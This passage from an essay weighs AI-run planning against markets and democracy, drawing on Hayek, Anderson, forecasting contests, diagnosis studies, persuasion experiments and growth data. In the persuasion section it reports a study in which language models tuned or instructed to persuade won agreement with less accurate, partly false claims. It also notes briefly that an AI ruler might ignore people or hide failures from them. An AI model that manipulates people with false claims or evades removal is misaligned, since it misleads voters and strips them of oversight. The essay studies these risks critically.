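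Goldfarb's outcome also depends on who controls the AI. He expects wide access if several developers compete, but warns that it would also help people who want to launch cyberattacks or spread misinformation. But if a million independent restaurants all follow the same model's advice, they keep their decision rights but lose much of their independent judgment. Jury theory describes the same problem when voters follow an opinion leader. In a Project Syndicate essay, Acemoglu raises the same worry about a world in which much of humanity gets its information from one model.

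### Knowledge that choice creates

In the café model, the knowledge that AI carries to headquarters already exists. In a 1968 lecture, Hayek described competition as a way to discover facts that would otherwise stay unknown or unused. He said that much of people's knowledge is an ability to spot opportunities, which they can use well only when prices show them what others want.

Cosmos Institute illustrates this with the Walkman, the portable cassette player that Sony launched in 1979. Sony's surveys found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record, and the rest of the company objected. But co-founder Akio Morita had noticed people carrying large stereos to the beach, and he went ahead. Cosmos Institute argues that no data about what consumers said they wanted could have produced the Walkman, since people came to want it partly because it existed.

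But Morita had evidence about what people did, and an AI system could have noticed it too. The example supports letting many people try out ideas that most others reject, which markets do and elections mostly don't. It doesn't support majority rule, since a vote within Sony would have stopped the Walkman.

Another of Cosmos Institute's examples, from the economist Israel Kirzner, works less well. A mother pays five dollars for a toy to calm her teething child, then sees that it is only marbles in a plastic container. She had marbles in her kitchen but hadn't thought of using them. Kirzner uses the story to show that having information differs from being alert to its uses. Yet an AI adviser that knew about the marbles might well have suggested them.

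Martinelli makes the strongest claim, that no AI technology could ever replace the market. He distinguishes agents that pursue goals set for them from "proactive" agents that generate new goals, and argues that only human entrepreneurs are proactive in the way an economy needs. But whether AI systems can generate useful goals is an empirical question that can't be settled in advance by argument. Martinelli also sets a very high standard for successful planning. In a town of 1,000 people, the planner would have to give each person exactly what they would have chosen in a free market. Someone who cares about outcomes could accept some mismatches if the plan did more good elsewhere.

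More intelligence therefore weakens the argument from discovery without removing it. A planner could produce a small batch of a new product and see who buys it, and the planner would need fewer of these trials if AI could predict people's choices well. But the planner learns what people want from a trial only if they can refuse the product, so people would need control over their own money, though they wouldn't need any power over the planner.

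It is hard to measure how much would be lost without competition. Hayek noted that we use competition only where we don't already know the answer, so we can't check what share of the possible discoveries it has made. He relied instead on a broad comparison of societies that used competition with societies that didn't. Simulations haven't measured this loss either. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* compares rules for central and divided planning, but its experiment does not yet include a common discovery problem. Discovery can also do harm, and *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure* (2013) argues that competition through innovation has ambiguous effects because nobody can predict its consequences.

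Good advice may also reduce the knowledge that people produce. MIT Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) explains that people who study a question for their own purposes usually also add to general knowledge. If an AI system gives them a good answer, they have less reason to study. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) build a model in which general knowledge can eventually vanish if advice exceeds a certain accuracy and people readily cut back their own effort. People can then be better off with a moderately accurate adviser than with a very accurate one. An AI system that did its own research might replace some of the lost knowledge, but it would have more trouble replacing what people used to learn about their own circumstances, unless it could observe those circumstances itself.

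### Rulers who know and do harm

A planner could have every relevant fact and still do terrible things. In his Project Syndicate essay, Acemoglu gives the example of the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. He writes that Stalin had enough information and used it to extract as much grain as possible, and better computers would have made the extraction more efficient.

The café model leaves out this danger because the parties choose the owner together and for their joint benefit, a choice Ukrainian farmers did not have. Greater intelligence does not by itself correct bad aims, and it makes a ruler who has them more dangerous. An AI planner might have better aims than Stalin, but its skill at planning would not be evidence that it did.

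### From prices to elections

Hayek's argument applies only partly to politics. Shippers and shopkeepers decide about their own business, which they know well, and lose money if they are wrong. Voters decide for everyone, mostly about matters they know little about, and one vote hardly ever changes the result. If an AI system made all collective decisions, people could still run shops and buy what they liked. His argument supports leaving them those choices, but is little help in deciding who should set taxes.

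Elizabeth Anderson (2006) offers a political counterpart in *The Epistemology of Democracy*, which describes democracy as a way to pool information spread widely among different kinds of people. She draws on the American philosopher John Dewey, who thought societies should treat policies as experiments. A government tries a policy, people find out how it affects them, and they use elections and protests to tell the government what went wrong. Anderson's case study is community forestry groups in South Asia, which learned less than they could have because they suppressed women's participation. If women gather most of a village's firewood, for instance, they will be the first to notice that a new rule has closed the wrong part of the forest.

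Dispersed knowledge gives a better reason to include everyone than jury theorems do. A few thousand voters can stand in for millions when all are judging the same question, but a sample can easily miss a local harm. Suppose a policy poisons the wells of 5,000 people in a country of 50 million. A random sample of 1,000 citizens has about a 90% chance of including none of them, so to learn of the harm, the government has to let anyone complain.

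As far as elections and protests are sources of information, Anderson's argument requires only that people be heard. A ruler who wanted good outcomes could run an excellent complaints service without giving anyone power, and an AI system could read every message and test every well.

Feedback corrects a policy only if somebody acts on it. Stalin's government could have received a perfect report from every village and taken the grain anyway. Protest can pressure a ruler who knows about a harm and doesn't care, but a ruler with enough force can ignore it. An election lets people remove even a ruler who denies that anything is wrong. Power also affects the information rulers receive, since people may stop complaining if nothing changes or if they fear punishment.

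When a ruler's aims are in doubt, Anderson's argument requires people to decide something, though perhaps only whether to keep the ruler. It fits an arrangement in which an AI system makes everyday policy and voters can overrule or replace it. It gives less support to a referendum on every question. Elections also give crude feedback, because one vote covers hundreds of policies and comes years after many of them, and voters may punish a government for a drought. Some autocracies have achieved rapid growth without elections, so the practical value of this feedback is partly a historical question.

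The right to remove a ruler also depends on information that the ruler might control. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that large AI systems could become gatekeepers of public discussion as they take over search, summaries and the selection of news. If voters got their news only through the system whose policy had poisoned the wells, they might re-elect it without hearing of the harm.

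## Experiments comparing human crowds, AI systems and the two combined

How much people can add to an AI adviser depends on how often people are wrong, how often the AI is wrong, and how often both are wrong on the same question. These rates have to be measured rather than derived from a theorem, and researchers have begun to measure them in forecasting contests, simulated clinics and online experiments.

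### Forecasting contests

Forecasting is a good test of judgement because nobody knows the answers in advance, so an AI system can't have memorised them. ForecastBench, a contest run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with members of the public and with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. The institute generates some questions automatically from data such as share prices, and takes others from prediction markets and similar platforms. It grades forecasters by their Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability they gave and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

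In the first human round, in 2024, superforecasters clearly beat the best model, and the public's median forecast came second. By October 2025 the public had dropped to 22nd place, but superforecasters still led the best AI system by 0.017 points, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. The models' score had improved from 0.117 to 0.102 over a year, and the institute extrapolated that they would match superforecasters in November 2026.

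In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind that performed statistically indistinguishably from superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions, many of which concern one-off events. The system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for news, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to turn them into a final answer.

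The superforecasters in this comparison made their forecasts in 2024 and answered different questions from the newest models, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems are being compared with human forecasts from two years ago. Good Judgment sells superforecasts and has an interest in the result, but the institute also concedes that its adjustment becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned a new human round for the autumn of 2026.

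The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the problem by giving people and AI systems ("bots") the same questions at the same time. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters ("Pros") answered 99 of them, and the organisers hid their answers from the bots. Metaculus then compared the Pros' combined forecast with that of the ten best bots, chosen by their results on the other questions. The table adds the summer figure from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

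| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

If the two teams were equally good, a gap as large as the summer one would occur by chance more than 90% of the time. The Pros kept a small lead as individuals. Nine of the ten beat every bot in the spring, and four did in the summer.

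AI systems have done just as well in the Metaculus Cup, where anyone can compete. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first. De Neufville works with Preseen, a firm that builds such systems. In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, and that general chatbots are only about six months behind the specialised systems.

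This weakens one defence of epistemic democracy, which is that most public questions, unlike Fabienne Peter's example of the bridge, have no engineer who knows the answer. On questions about what will happen in the next few months, an AI system can now serve as that expert. It is also cheap, whereas Alexander notes that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks.

### Diagnosing difficult cases

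Microsoft's researchers published a similar comparison for medicine in *Science* in October 2026. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The researchers took 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and gave the doctor or AI system only two or three sentences about each patient. The diagnostician then had to ask questions, order tests and decide when to commit to a diagnosis. One AI model had access to the patient's file and revealed only what the diagnostician asked for. If the diagnostician ordered a test that the original doctors had never run, the model generated a result consistent with the case. Another model compared the final diagnosis with the published one.

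Microsoft's system diagnosed 83% of cases correctly. According to iNews24's *Better Than a Doctor* (2026), a Korean news report, general physicians got 22% right from memory and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. On American emergency admissions, the system was right 80% of the time and the doctors 47%.

The system uses a single language model to play a panel of five doctors. One ranks the possible diseases, one picks tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one watches the costs and one checks the others' work. In the 2025 version, the panel was right in 79.9% of cases and the same model without the panel in 78.6%, but the panel spent about $2,400 per patient instead of $7,850. Across models from several companies, the panel raised accuracy by 11 percentage points on average. Dividing a task into roles can therefore help even when all the panel members have the same training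 and blind spots, though for the strongest model the main benefit was lower spending.

The doctors in the study worked alone, but the technology site TechCrunch pointed out that hospitals normally give cases this hard to specialists or teams. We can therefore learn little from the results about how the system would compare with a group of doctors. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that a simulation can't show whether patients would do better. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

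Researchers at the same hospital and Harvard Medical School had already tested an OpenAI model on records of real emergency patients. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reports that the model matched and often outperformed doctors at diagnosis. Gustavo Carneiro, an AI researcher quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, stressed that the task was to give a second opinion from the records, which is easier than treating someone in real time.

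AI systems can also be right without helping a colleague much. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes a test of 21 models on 29 cases. All the models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, but they were poor at listing the other diseases a doctor should consider, and a doctor needs that list to check a model's answer.

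### When a weaker judge still helps

Someone who is less accurate than an AI system can still improve its answers. Suppose that both estimate the same quantity and that neither leans high or low on average. The AI's typical error is a, the person's is b, and the correlation between their errors is r. If we average the two estimates and give the person a share w of the weight, the expected squared error is

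(1 − w)²a² + w²b² + 2w(1 − w)rab

When w is zero, the slope of this expression is 2a(rb − a). A little weight on the person therefore reduces the error exactly when

r < a/b

A person whose typical error is twice the AI's can help if the correlation between their errors is below one half. The table shows how much such a person contributes, with the squared error of the AI alone set at 1.

| Correlation of errors (r) | Best weight for the person | Squared error at the best weight | Squared error at equal weights |
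|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 0.2 | 14% | 0.91 | 1.45 |
| 0.4 | 6% | 0.99 | 1.65 |
| 0.6 | none | 1.00 | 1.85 |

The right-hand column shows the risk of giving everyone an equal say. At a correlation of 0.2, the person's input can cut the squared error by 9%, but giving the person an equal vote raises it by 45%.

The possible gain also shrinks as the AI improves. If the person's typical error is ten times the AI's, averaging in the person's estimate helps only if the correlation between their errors is below 0.1. Even with no correlation, the best weight on the person's estimate is 1% and the gain is 1%. Many independent people could still provide a useful correction together, but only if nothing misleads them all in the same way.

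When one person and a more accurate AI answer a yes-or-no question, the best weights never let the person outvote the AI, so the person helps only if someone knows when the AI is less reliable than usual. A doctor can contribute more to a diagnosis, by naming a disease that the AI never considered.

### Doctors and models in one group

In a 2025 study, Nikolas Zöller and colleagues took 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses that doctors had written for 2,133 short case descriptions, and asked five language models to diagnose the same cases. They then automatically merged the lists from different mixtures of doctors and models, giving more weight to diagnoses that ranked higher on a list.

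The five models together did better than 85% of the individual doctors. But groups of doctors and models did better than either alone, in most specialties and at every level of experience. This was because doctors and models made different kinds of mistakes, and when the models failed, doctors often knew the right answer.

These models date from 2023 and early 2024, and the best current systems miss fewer answers that doctors could supply. The design also favoured independence as much as possible, because the doctors wrote their lists without seeing the models' answers and a formula set the weights.

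In most workplaces people see the AI's answer and then decide what to do with it. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments of this kind, published between 2020 and 2023. People working with AI usually did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The result depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. When sorting photographs of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. The AI was better at spotting fake hotel reviews, with 73% right against 55% for people, and the two together got 69% right.

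People who are better at a task than the AI can apparently also tell when to trust it, while those who are worse overrule it at the wrong times. AI systems have come to outperform people at many more tasks since 2023, so the hotel review case is probably the better guide to the future.

In 2023 Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues gave professional radiologists X-ray cases with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's history. The history improved their diagnoses, but on average the predictions did not, even though the AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight relative to their own impressions. They also treated the predictions as independent of their own judgment, when both came from the same image. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that unless someone corrects these mistakes, it is better to give most cases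 to either the radiologist or the AI alone.

Ethan Goh and colleagues found much the same in 2024 with 50 doctors and the language model GPT-4. Doctors who could consult the model scored 76% on a test of diagnostic reasoning, only slightly more than the 74% scored by those who couldn't, while the model by itself scored about 90%.

### What a human crowd knows that the models don't

Forecasting gives newer evidence about whether people still add information. On ForecastBench's market questions, every forecaster receives the current market price, which combines the opinions of many traders, so a system can score well by repeating that price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked all 527 forecasters tested by August 2026. Of those with enough finished questions, 442 did worse than the price they were given, and none did reliably better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median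 came closest.

*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) tested whether mixing a forecast with the market price predicts events better than the price alone. Over 25 rounds, the leading models added almost nothing, and larger models added no more than smaller ones. Superforecasters added at least ten times as much, though only one round of human forecasts was available.

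In 2025 Rohan Alur and colleagues tested the AIA Forecaster, an AI system, on heavily traded prediction markets. It was less accurate than the market, but a mixture of the two beat the market alone. The researchers also reported that the system had matched superforecasters, with a Brier score of 0.108 against their 0.111. *AI forecasting in 2026* treats the comparison with superforecasters with caution because the system made its forecasts after the events had happened, so a web search might have revealed some of the outcomes.

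So an AI system can match the best human forecasters partly by reading what other people think. If it replaced those people, it would lose one of its sources. This doesn't explain the results on Metaculus, where the bots never saw the Pros' answers, but those bots also rely on news that human reporters gather.

Adding more AI systems is a poor substitute for adding people with other information. In the spring contest, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pros, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Beyond ten, each increase in team size lowered the score until it levelled off at about 50 bots. In the summer, the team of ten scored −0.26 and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. The bots added later were weaker but had the same weight in the team's forecast, so a crowd of AI systems needs selection or weighting for the same reasons that a human crowd does.

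### Mistakes that models share

In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues tested how often more than 350 language models made the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among three wrong answers. Models from the same company had the most similar errors, but the largest and most accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. Shashwat Goel and colleagues also reported that year that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

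Agreement between two models is weaker evidence when they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each model is right 80% of the time, their mistakes are independent, and each wrong answer is chosen at random from three. They will agree on a wrong answer in about 1.3% of cases, and when they agree, they will be right 98% of the time. If they are just as accurate individually but are both wrong in 10% of cases, and give the same wrong answer in 60% of those, they will be right only 92% of the time when they agree. An agreed answer is then about four times as likely to be wrong as someone who assumed independent mistakes would expect.

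The trend towards similar mistakes suggests that competition between AI companies may not keep their models' errors independent. As the models improve, each makes fewer errors, but a larger share of the remaining errors may be common to all. Kohli's finding that nine AI judges are worth about two independent ones also suggests that models tend to make the same mistakes.

### Advice that makes people alike

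AI help can also make people's own ideas more similar. In an experiment published in 2024, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked 293 people to write very short stories and let some of them request ideas from an AI model. Readers judged stories by people who could request up to five ideas to be about 8% more novel and 9% more useful than stories by people who could request none. But the stories written with AI ideas were also more similar to one another.

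In 2025, Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch reanalysed experiments on brainstorming and found an extreme case of similar answers. In one task, people had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. Nine participants who had used ChatGPT separately gave their toy the same name, "Build-a-Breeze Castle". They hadn't copied one another, but they had all consulted the same source, so in Hong and Page's terms they counted as a single solver.

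Such tasks reward variety, but more uniform answers are not always worse. If everyone has moved towards a correct answer, the group has lost nothing on that question. The risk is that the source will be wrong on the next question and enough people will copy it to pass the copying threshold.

Consulting several AI systems improves accuracy up to a point, as Tsuchiya and Baba found with panels of three, but several systems can also exert more pressure than one. Tianqi Song and colleagues had people discuss social issues with either a single AI agent or a group of agents that shared an opinion. Those who faced a group felt more social pressure and moved further towards the agents' view. The additional agents added no independent evidence, since the researchers had assigned their opinions. A person can't easily tell such a panel from one whose members reached the same conclusion separately.

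### Machines that look for common ground

AI systems can mediate between people as well as advise them individually. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an experiment with a system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whose theory of democracy rests on free and reasoned discussion.

Small groups of British participants considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person wrote an opinion privately. A language model then drafted many possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predicted rankings to simulate an election and showed the group the winning statements. The members ranked and criticised them, and the system wrote a revised version in response.

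More than 5,700 people took part across the experiments. They preferred the AI's statements 56% of the time to those of human mediators, who were ordinary participants rather than trained professionals. Outside judges also rated the AI's statements as clearer and fairer. Agreement among group members rose by about eight percentage points after the process, and the revised statements incorporated minority objections. The team found similar results when it repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to resemble the British population.

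People might agree more because they learned from each other's arguments, or only because a well-written compromise appealed to them. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement, not knowledge, and their system does not check facts. If all five members of a group believe the same falsehood about crime rates, the system can produce a well-written statement that repeats it.

In 2024, Andrew Konya and colleagues used related methods in a much harder setting, online dialogues with more than a hundred Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. AI tools helped turn the participants' contributions into joint demands, which people on each side then voted on. At least 84% of the participants on each side supported the final demands. Because the participants already worked for peace, the result shows that the method can find existing agreement, but not that it can create agreement in the wider Israeli and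 Palestinian populations.

In both projects, participants made the final decision on the text. The Habermas Machine predicted their rankings but then collected the real ones, so its designers could see where the predictions were wrong.

### Persuasion and knowledge

The same skill with words can persuade people without informing them. In 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues ran one of the largest experiments on this. Almost 77,000 people in Britain talked about politics with one of 19 language models. The conversations covered 707 issues, and the researchers checked more than 466,000 of the models' factual claims.

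Training a model specifically to persuade raised its effect on people's opinions by up to 51%, and the choice of instructions raised it by up to 27%. Tailoring the message to the individual had a much smaller effect. Filling the conversation with facts and evidence, or with claims that sounded like them, worked best. But the changes that made models more persuasive generally made them less accurate. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to focus on information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%.

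A voter in such a conversation hears more evidence and may feel better informed, yet leave with more false beliefs. The study also suggests that an electorate could become more alike for bad reasons, because one persuasive model talking to millions of people would push them all in the same direction.

AI can inform people when nobody has instructed it to persuade them. In 2025, Lennart Luettgau and colleagues had about 2,900 British participants research political topics, either by talking with an AI system or by searching the internet. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, by about the same amount. An AI adviser therefore improves a voter's knowledge about as much as a search engine does, which is a respectable result but a smaller one than AI's forecasting record might lead us to expect. The limit may be how much people take in during a short session.

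The two results are compatible because the systems had different instructions. So for an electorate, the aims of whoever instructs the model matter at least as much as the model's skill. Neither experiment tested whether groups that became better informed then made better joint decisions.

### Predicting people instead of asking them

If an AI system could predict what everyone would answer, a ruler wouldn't need to consult anyone. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues tested how close models come to this. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans about their lives and views for about two hours each. The researchers then gave each transcript to a language model and had it answer questions as that person.

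The model matched 69% of people's answers on the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire about attitudes. When the same participants retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated only 81% of their own answers. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 85%, which most reports of the study quote. Models given only a person's age, sex, race and political leaning reached 71% on the same scale, so the interview added 14 percentage points. In games where people had to share or risk real money, the interview gave no clear advantage.

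Later tests have had less favorable results. In 2025 Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues built "digital twins" of Americans from their answers to hundreds of questions, and compared the twins with the people in 19 new studies. The twins' answers were 75% accurate, but models given only basic demographic facts were just as accurate. The correlation between twins and people was about 0.2, so the twins captured little of what made one person's answers differ from another's. The twins did worst on politics, and were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or strong political views.

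Averages are much easier to predict than individuals. In 2024, Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 predict the results of 70 American survey experiments, including some not yet published when the model was trained. The correlation between the predicted and actual effects was 0.85.

High accuracy about individuals doesn't guarantee the right majority, however. Suppose that 48% of citizens favour a proposal and 52% oppose it. A model recognises 95% of the supporters but only 90% of the opponents, so it is right about 92.4% of the people. It will predict support from

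0.48 × 0.95 + 0.52 × 0.10 = 50.8%

of them, and so get the majority wrong. Simulating a hundred million citizens instead of a thousand doesn't help, because the error leans the same way every time. A random poll of 10,000 real people would get the majority right almost every time, although each of them speaks only for themselves.

The pattern in the digital twins makes such a lean likely. If the model simulates educated moderates best and extrapolates from them to everyone else, it will misrepresent the people whose circumstances differ most from the typical case. Those people are also the most likely to know of a harm that nobody else has noticed. A two-hour interview can't record tacit knowledge, and it describes the person only as they were that day. If a policy poisons a village's wells a month later, the simulated villagers will still report that the water is fine until someone updates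 the model.

Better models and fresher data will reduce these errors. But the only way to measure them is to compare the simulated answers with those of real people, so even a ruler who relied on simulations would have to keep consulting a sample of citizens.

### Questions that no later event settles

Nearly all the experiments on accuracy use questions whose answers can be checked within months. They show that AI systems now match or surpass good human judges on many such questions. A policy decision usually requires a different kind of forecast, about what would happen if the government did one thing rather than another. Alexander calls these conditional forecasts and puts them first on his list of abilities researchers still have to test.

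Conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if a particular decision is made, are hard to score. If a government considers ten plans for its hospitals and adopts one, nobody will find out what the other nine would have done. Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead, because it may reflect what tends to accompany a decision rather than what the decision would cause. Central banks tend to cut interest rates when a recession is coming, so a forecaster might rightly predict high unemployment if rates are cut. A government that forbade the cut for this reason would make the unemployment worse.

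Human and AI decisions are also hard to compare when people disagree about aims. Imagine that a new reservoir would protect two million people from water shortages but flood a village of 900. Two citizens can accept the same forecast and still vote differently, because one thinks nobody should lose a home to spare others from water restrictions. No experiment could show that an AI system weighs the two sides better, since no later event reveals the right weights. Researchers can test whether the system predicts how people would weigh them, or whether it can write a compromise that most people accept. But a high approval rating is at best indirect evidence that the compromise is good.

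An AI system that judges well on questions we can check may not judge well on questions we can't. Extrapolating from one to the other is no safer for a machine than for a voting procedure that epistemic democrats calibrate on uncontroversial cases. Developers can train a forecasting system on thousands of questions that have already been resolved. But on questions about aims, the feedback comes from human approval, and the persuasion experiments show that a system can win approval with false claims.

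The experiments also don't test the effects of power. Volunteers spent a few minutes or hours on each task, and the researchers decided what to do with their answers. The volunteers couldn't remove an adviser, and no adviser had a reason to ignore the group or hide a failure from it. The experiments therefore can't show how people judge after twenty years of relying on AI, or how a ruler behaves once nobody can replace it. Evidence about rulers has to come from places where they held real power for a long time.

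## The record of governments ruled by many and by few

In the data Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019) compiled for *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, average income per person between 1960 and 2010 was about $8,100 a year in democracies and $2,100 elsewhere. Democracy need not be the cause, because wealth also helps democracies survive. According to Democracy Action Lab's *The Influence of Democracy on Economic Growth* (2025), a review of the research, democracies rarely collapse in rich countries but remain vulnerable in poor ones. Economists have therefore studied what happens to income after a country changes its system of government.

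### Income after democratisation

The data cover 175 countries, with 122 moves to democracy and 71 moves away from it. A simple before-and-after comparison would mislead, because democratisation tends to follow a slump, and economies often recover from slumps anyway. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore allow for each country's income in the previous four years, its lasting characteristics and whatever affected all countries in the same year. They estimate that democracy raises income per person by about 0.8% in the first year. About 96% of any gain carries over to the next year, when democracy adds another 0.8%, so the total gain approaches

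0.787 / (1 − 0.963) ≈ 21%

Most of the effect arrives within 25 to 30 years. The method assumes that countries about to democratise were not already heading for faster growth for some other reason. To check this, the researchers also used regional waves of democratisation, which depend less on any one country's economy, and estimated an effect of about 25%.

Other researchers have found that the estimate is sensitive to the choice of data and method. Eberhardt, in a comment also titled *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, found that dropping a small number of observations changed the results. When he let the effect differ between countries, he still found a gain, but only about half as large. In an extreme example from VoxEU's *Revisiting the causal effect of democracy on long-run development*, a different selection of the same data raises one estimate to almost 180%.

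There may be too few countries to measure democracy's effect on income well. Doucette (2024), in *What Can We Learn about the Effects of Democracy Using Cross-National Data?*, paired real income histories with real political histories at random, added an artificial effect of democracy and counted how often the standard method detected it. The added effect had to make countries about 16% richer for the method to detect it 80% of the time. When Doucette varied the usual choices of data and method, the average estimate of the real effect was about 9%. If the true effect is small, estimates that reach statistical significance may be far too large or have the wrong sign.

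The sharpest recent challenge is *Democracy and Growth in the 21st Century* (Narita 2021, revised 2025). Narita predicts each country's level of democracy from older facts about it, such as how many European settlers died there and which crops grow there, and then relates the predicted level to growth since 2001. In his median estimate, one standard deviation more democracy lowers growth by 2.2 percentage points a year. Satellite measurements of light at night, which governments can't easily falsify, give a similar result.

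But China and the United States are three standard deviations apart on Narita's index, so the estimate implies that China's political system would have added 6.6 points a year to American growth and made the American economy more than three times its actual size by 2019. It seems more likely that the historical facts also affect growth in other ways, such as through law or trade. Narita does give a reason to doubt that a benefit measured in the twentieth century still holds, and he finds that democracies have become more protectionist and have invested less.

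In a further re-estimate, *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu 2025, revised January 2026) separates personalist autocracies, where one person or a small elite holds power, from institutionalised ones, where a party, an army or a legislature limits the ruler. Average annual growth from 1961 to 2010 was 2.4% in democracies, 2.3% in institutionalised autocracies and 1.4% in personalist ones. Over fifty years, one extra point of growth makes a country 64% richer. Whenever autocracies lag behind democracies in the paper's statistical models, personalist regimes account for the gap. But the penalty is clear on only two of the paper's six measures of personalism. Doucette's simulations also suggest that cross-country data can seldom be used to detect differences between subgroups, so democracies may have an undetected advantage over institutionalised autocracies.

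The committee of twelve in the imagined prosperous world would probably count as personalist, because nobody outside it could limit its power. The record therefore gives some reason to expect such a committee to do worse than a broader government, but less reason to think that good average growth requires mass elections.

Democracy Action Lab concludes that democracies have no intrinsic economic advantage but grow more steadily. It cites a 2019 analysis of 188 studies that found a positive average effect, which often became insignificant once researchers controlled for education and skills. If democracies grow partly because they educate more people, however, controlling for education removes part of democracy's benefit. Democracy probably raises average income modestly, but a ruler only somewhat better than existing governments could match that.

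### Child deaths and famine

In data from Acemoglu and colleagues, child mortality averaged 77 deaths per 1,000 births in autocracies and 33 in democracies. Much of this gap reflects income. A 2012 study by Masayuki Kudamatsu comes closer to isolating the effect of democracy, because it compared babies born to the same mothers before and after democratisation in 28 African countries. Infant mortality fell by 1.2 percentage points, or 12% of its average level. Global results are more mixed. Blattman and colleagues find higher child mortality in personalist autocracies than in democracies, but no clear difference between institutionalised autocracies and democracies.

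The best-known claim about democracy and survival is the economist Amartya Sen's argument that no famine has ever taken place in a functioning democracy. About three million people died in Bengal in 1943 under British rule, and India has had no famine on that scale since independence. China's famine of 1959–61 killed perhaps thirty million. Sen attributed the difference to elected governments' fear that voters will punish them for a famine, and to a free press that reports hunger early. In China, local officials exaggerated their harvests to please their superiors, and by Sen's account the government at one point believed it had 100 million tonnes more grain than it did.

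Olivier Rubin, a political scientist, tested Sen's claim in 2009 against food crises under elected governments in the Indian state of Bihar in 1966, Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005. Malawi had sold its grain reserve before the shortage. Niger's president dismissed reports of hunger as propaganda and said his people looked well fed. Sen's defenders can reply that relief prevented mass death in Bihar, or that Malawi and Niger were not yet functioning democracies. But if every democracy that suffers a famine stops counting as a functioning one, the claim is impossible to refute. The weaker claim that no modern democracy has had a famine on the scale of Bengal's or China's still holds.

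A government can prevent famine and still let many people die in ordinary years. Sen and Jean Drèze calculated in 1989 that India's death rate was so much higher than China's that every eight years India had as many extra deaths as China had in the whole famine. Someone who judges only by outcomes has to count those deaths too. Chronic malnutrition rarely makes the news, whereas newspapers and opposition parties can easily make a scandal of a famine.

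### The spread of results

Autocracies have produced both the fastest growth and the worst collapses. *Autocracy and Variation in Economic Development Outcomes* (Knutsen, 2018) compares average yearly growth in income per person over each decade, using records from more than 180 countries, some going back to 1789.

| Average yearly growth over a decade | Autocracies | Democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.0% | 2.4% |
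| Standard deviation (percentage points) | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| Upper limit of the worst tenth of decades | −1.6% | +0.1% |
| Upper limit of the worst twentieth | −2.7% | −0.5% |

In one out of every twenty decades of autocratic rule, then, the average person lost about a quarter of their income or more. From 1950 to 2000, growth in the more autocratic countries ranged from about −2% a year in the Democratic Republic of Congo to almost 6% in Taiwan. Over 50 years at those rates, income falls to little more than a third of its starting level in the first country and rises about eighteenfold in the second. None of the more democratic countries was poorer in 2000 than in 1950.

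Part of the contrast comes from the kinds of country that tend to be autocratic. When Knutsen compares each country only with itself over time, the link between autocracy and unstable growth weakens, and one of his two measures of democracy no longer shows a significant effect. Blattman and colleagues find that institutionalised autocracies also have more variable growth than democracies, though average growth is almost the same.

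### When a ruler dies unexpectedly

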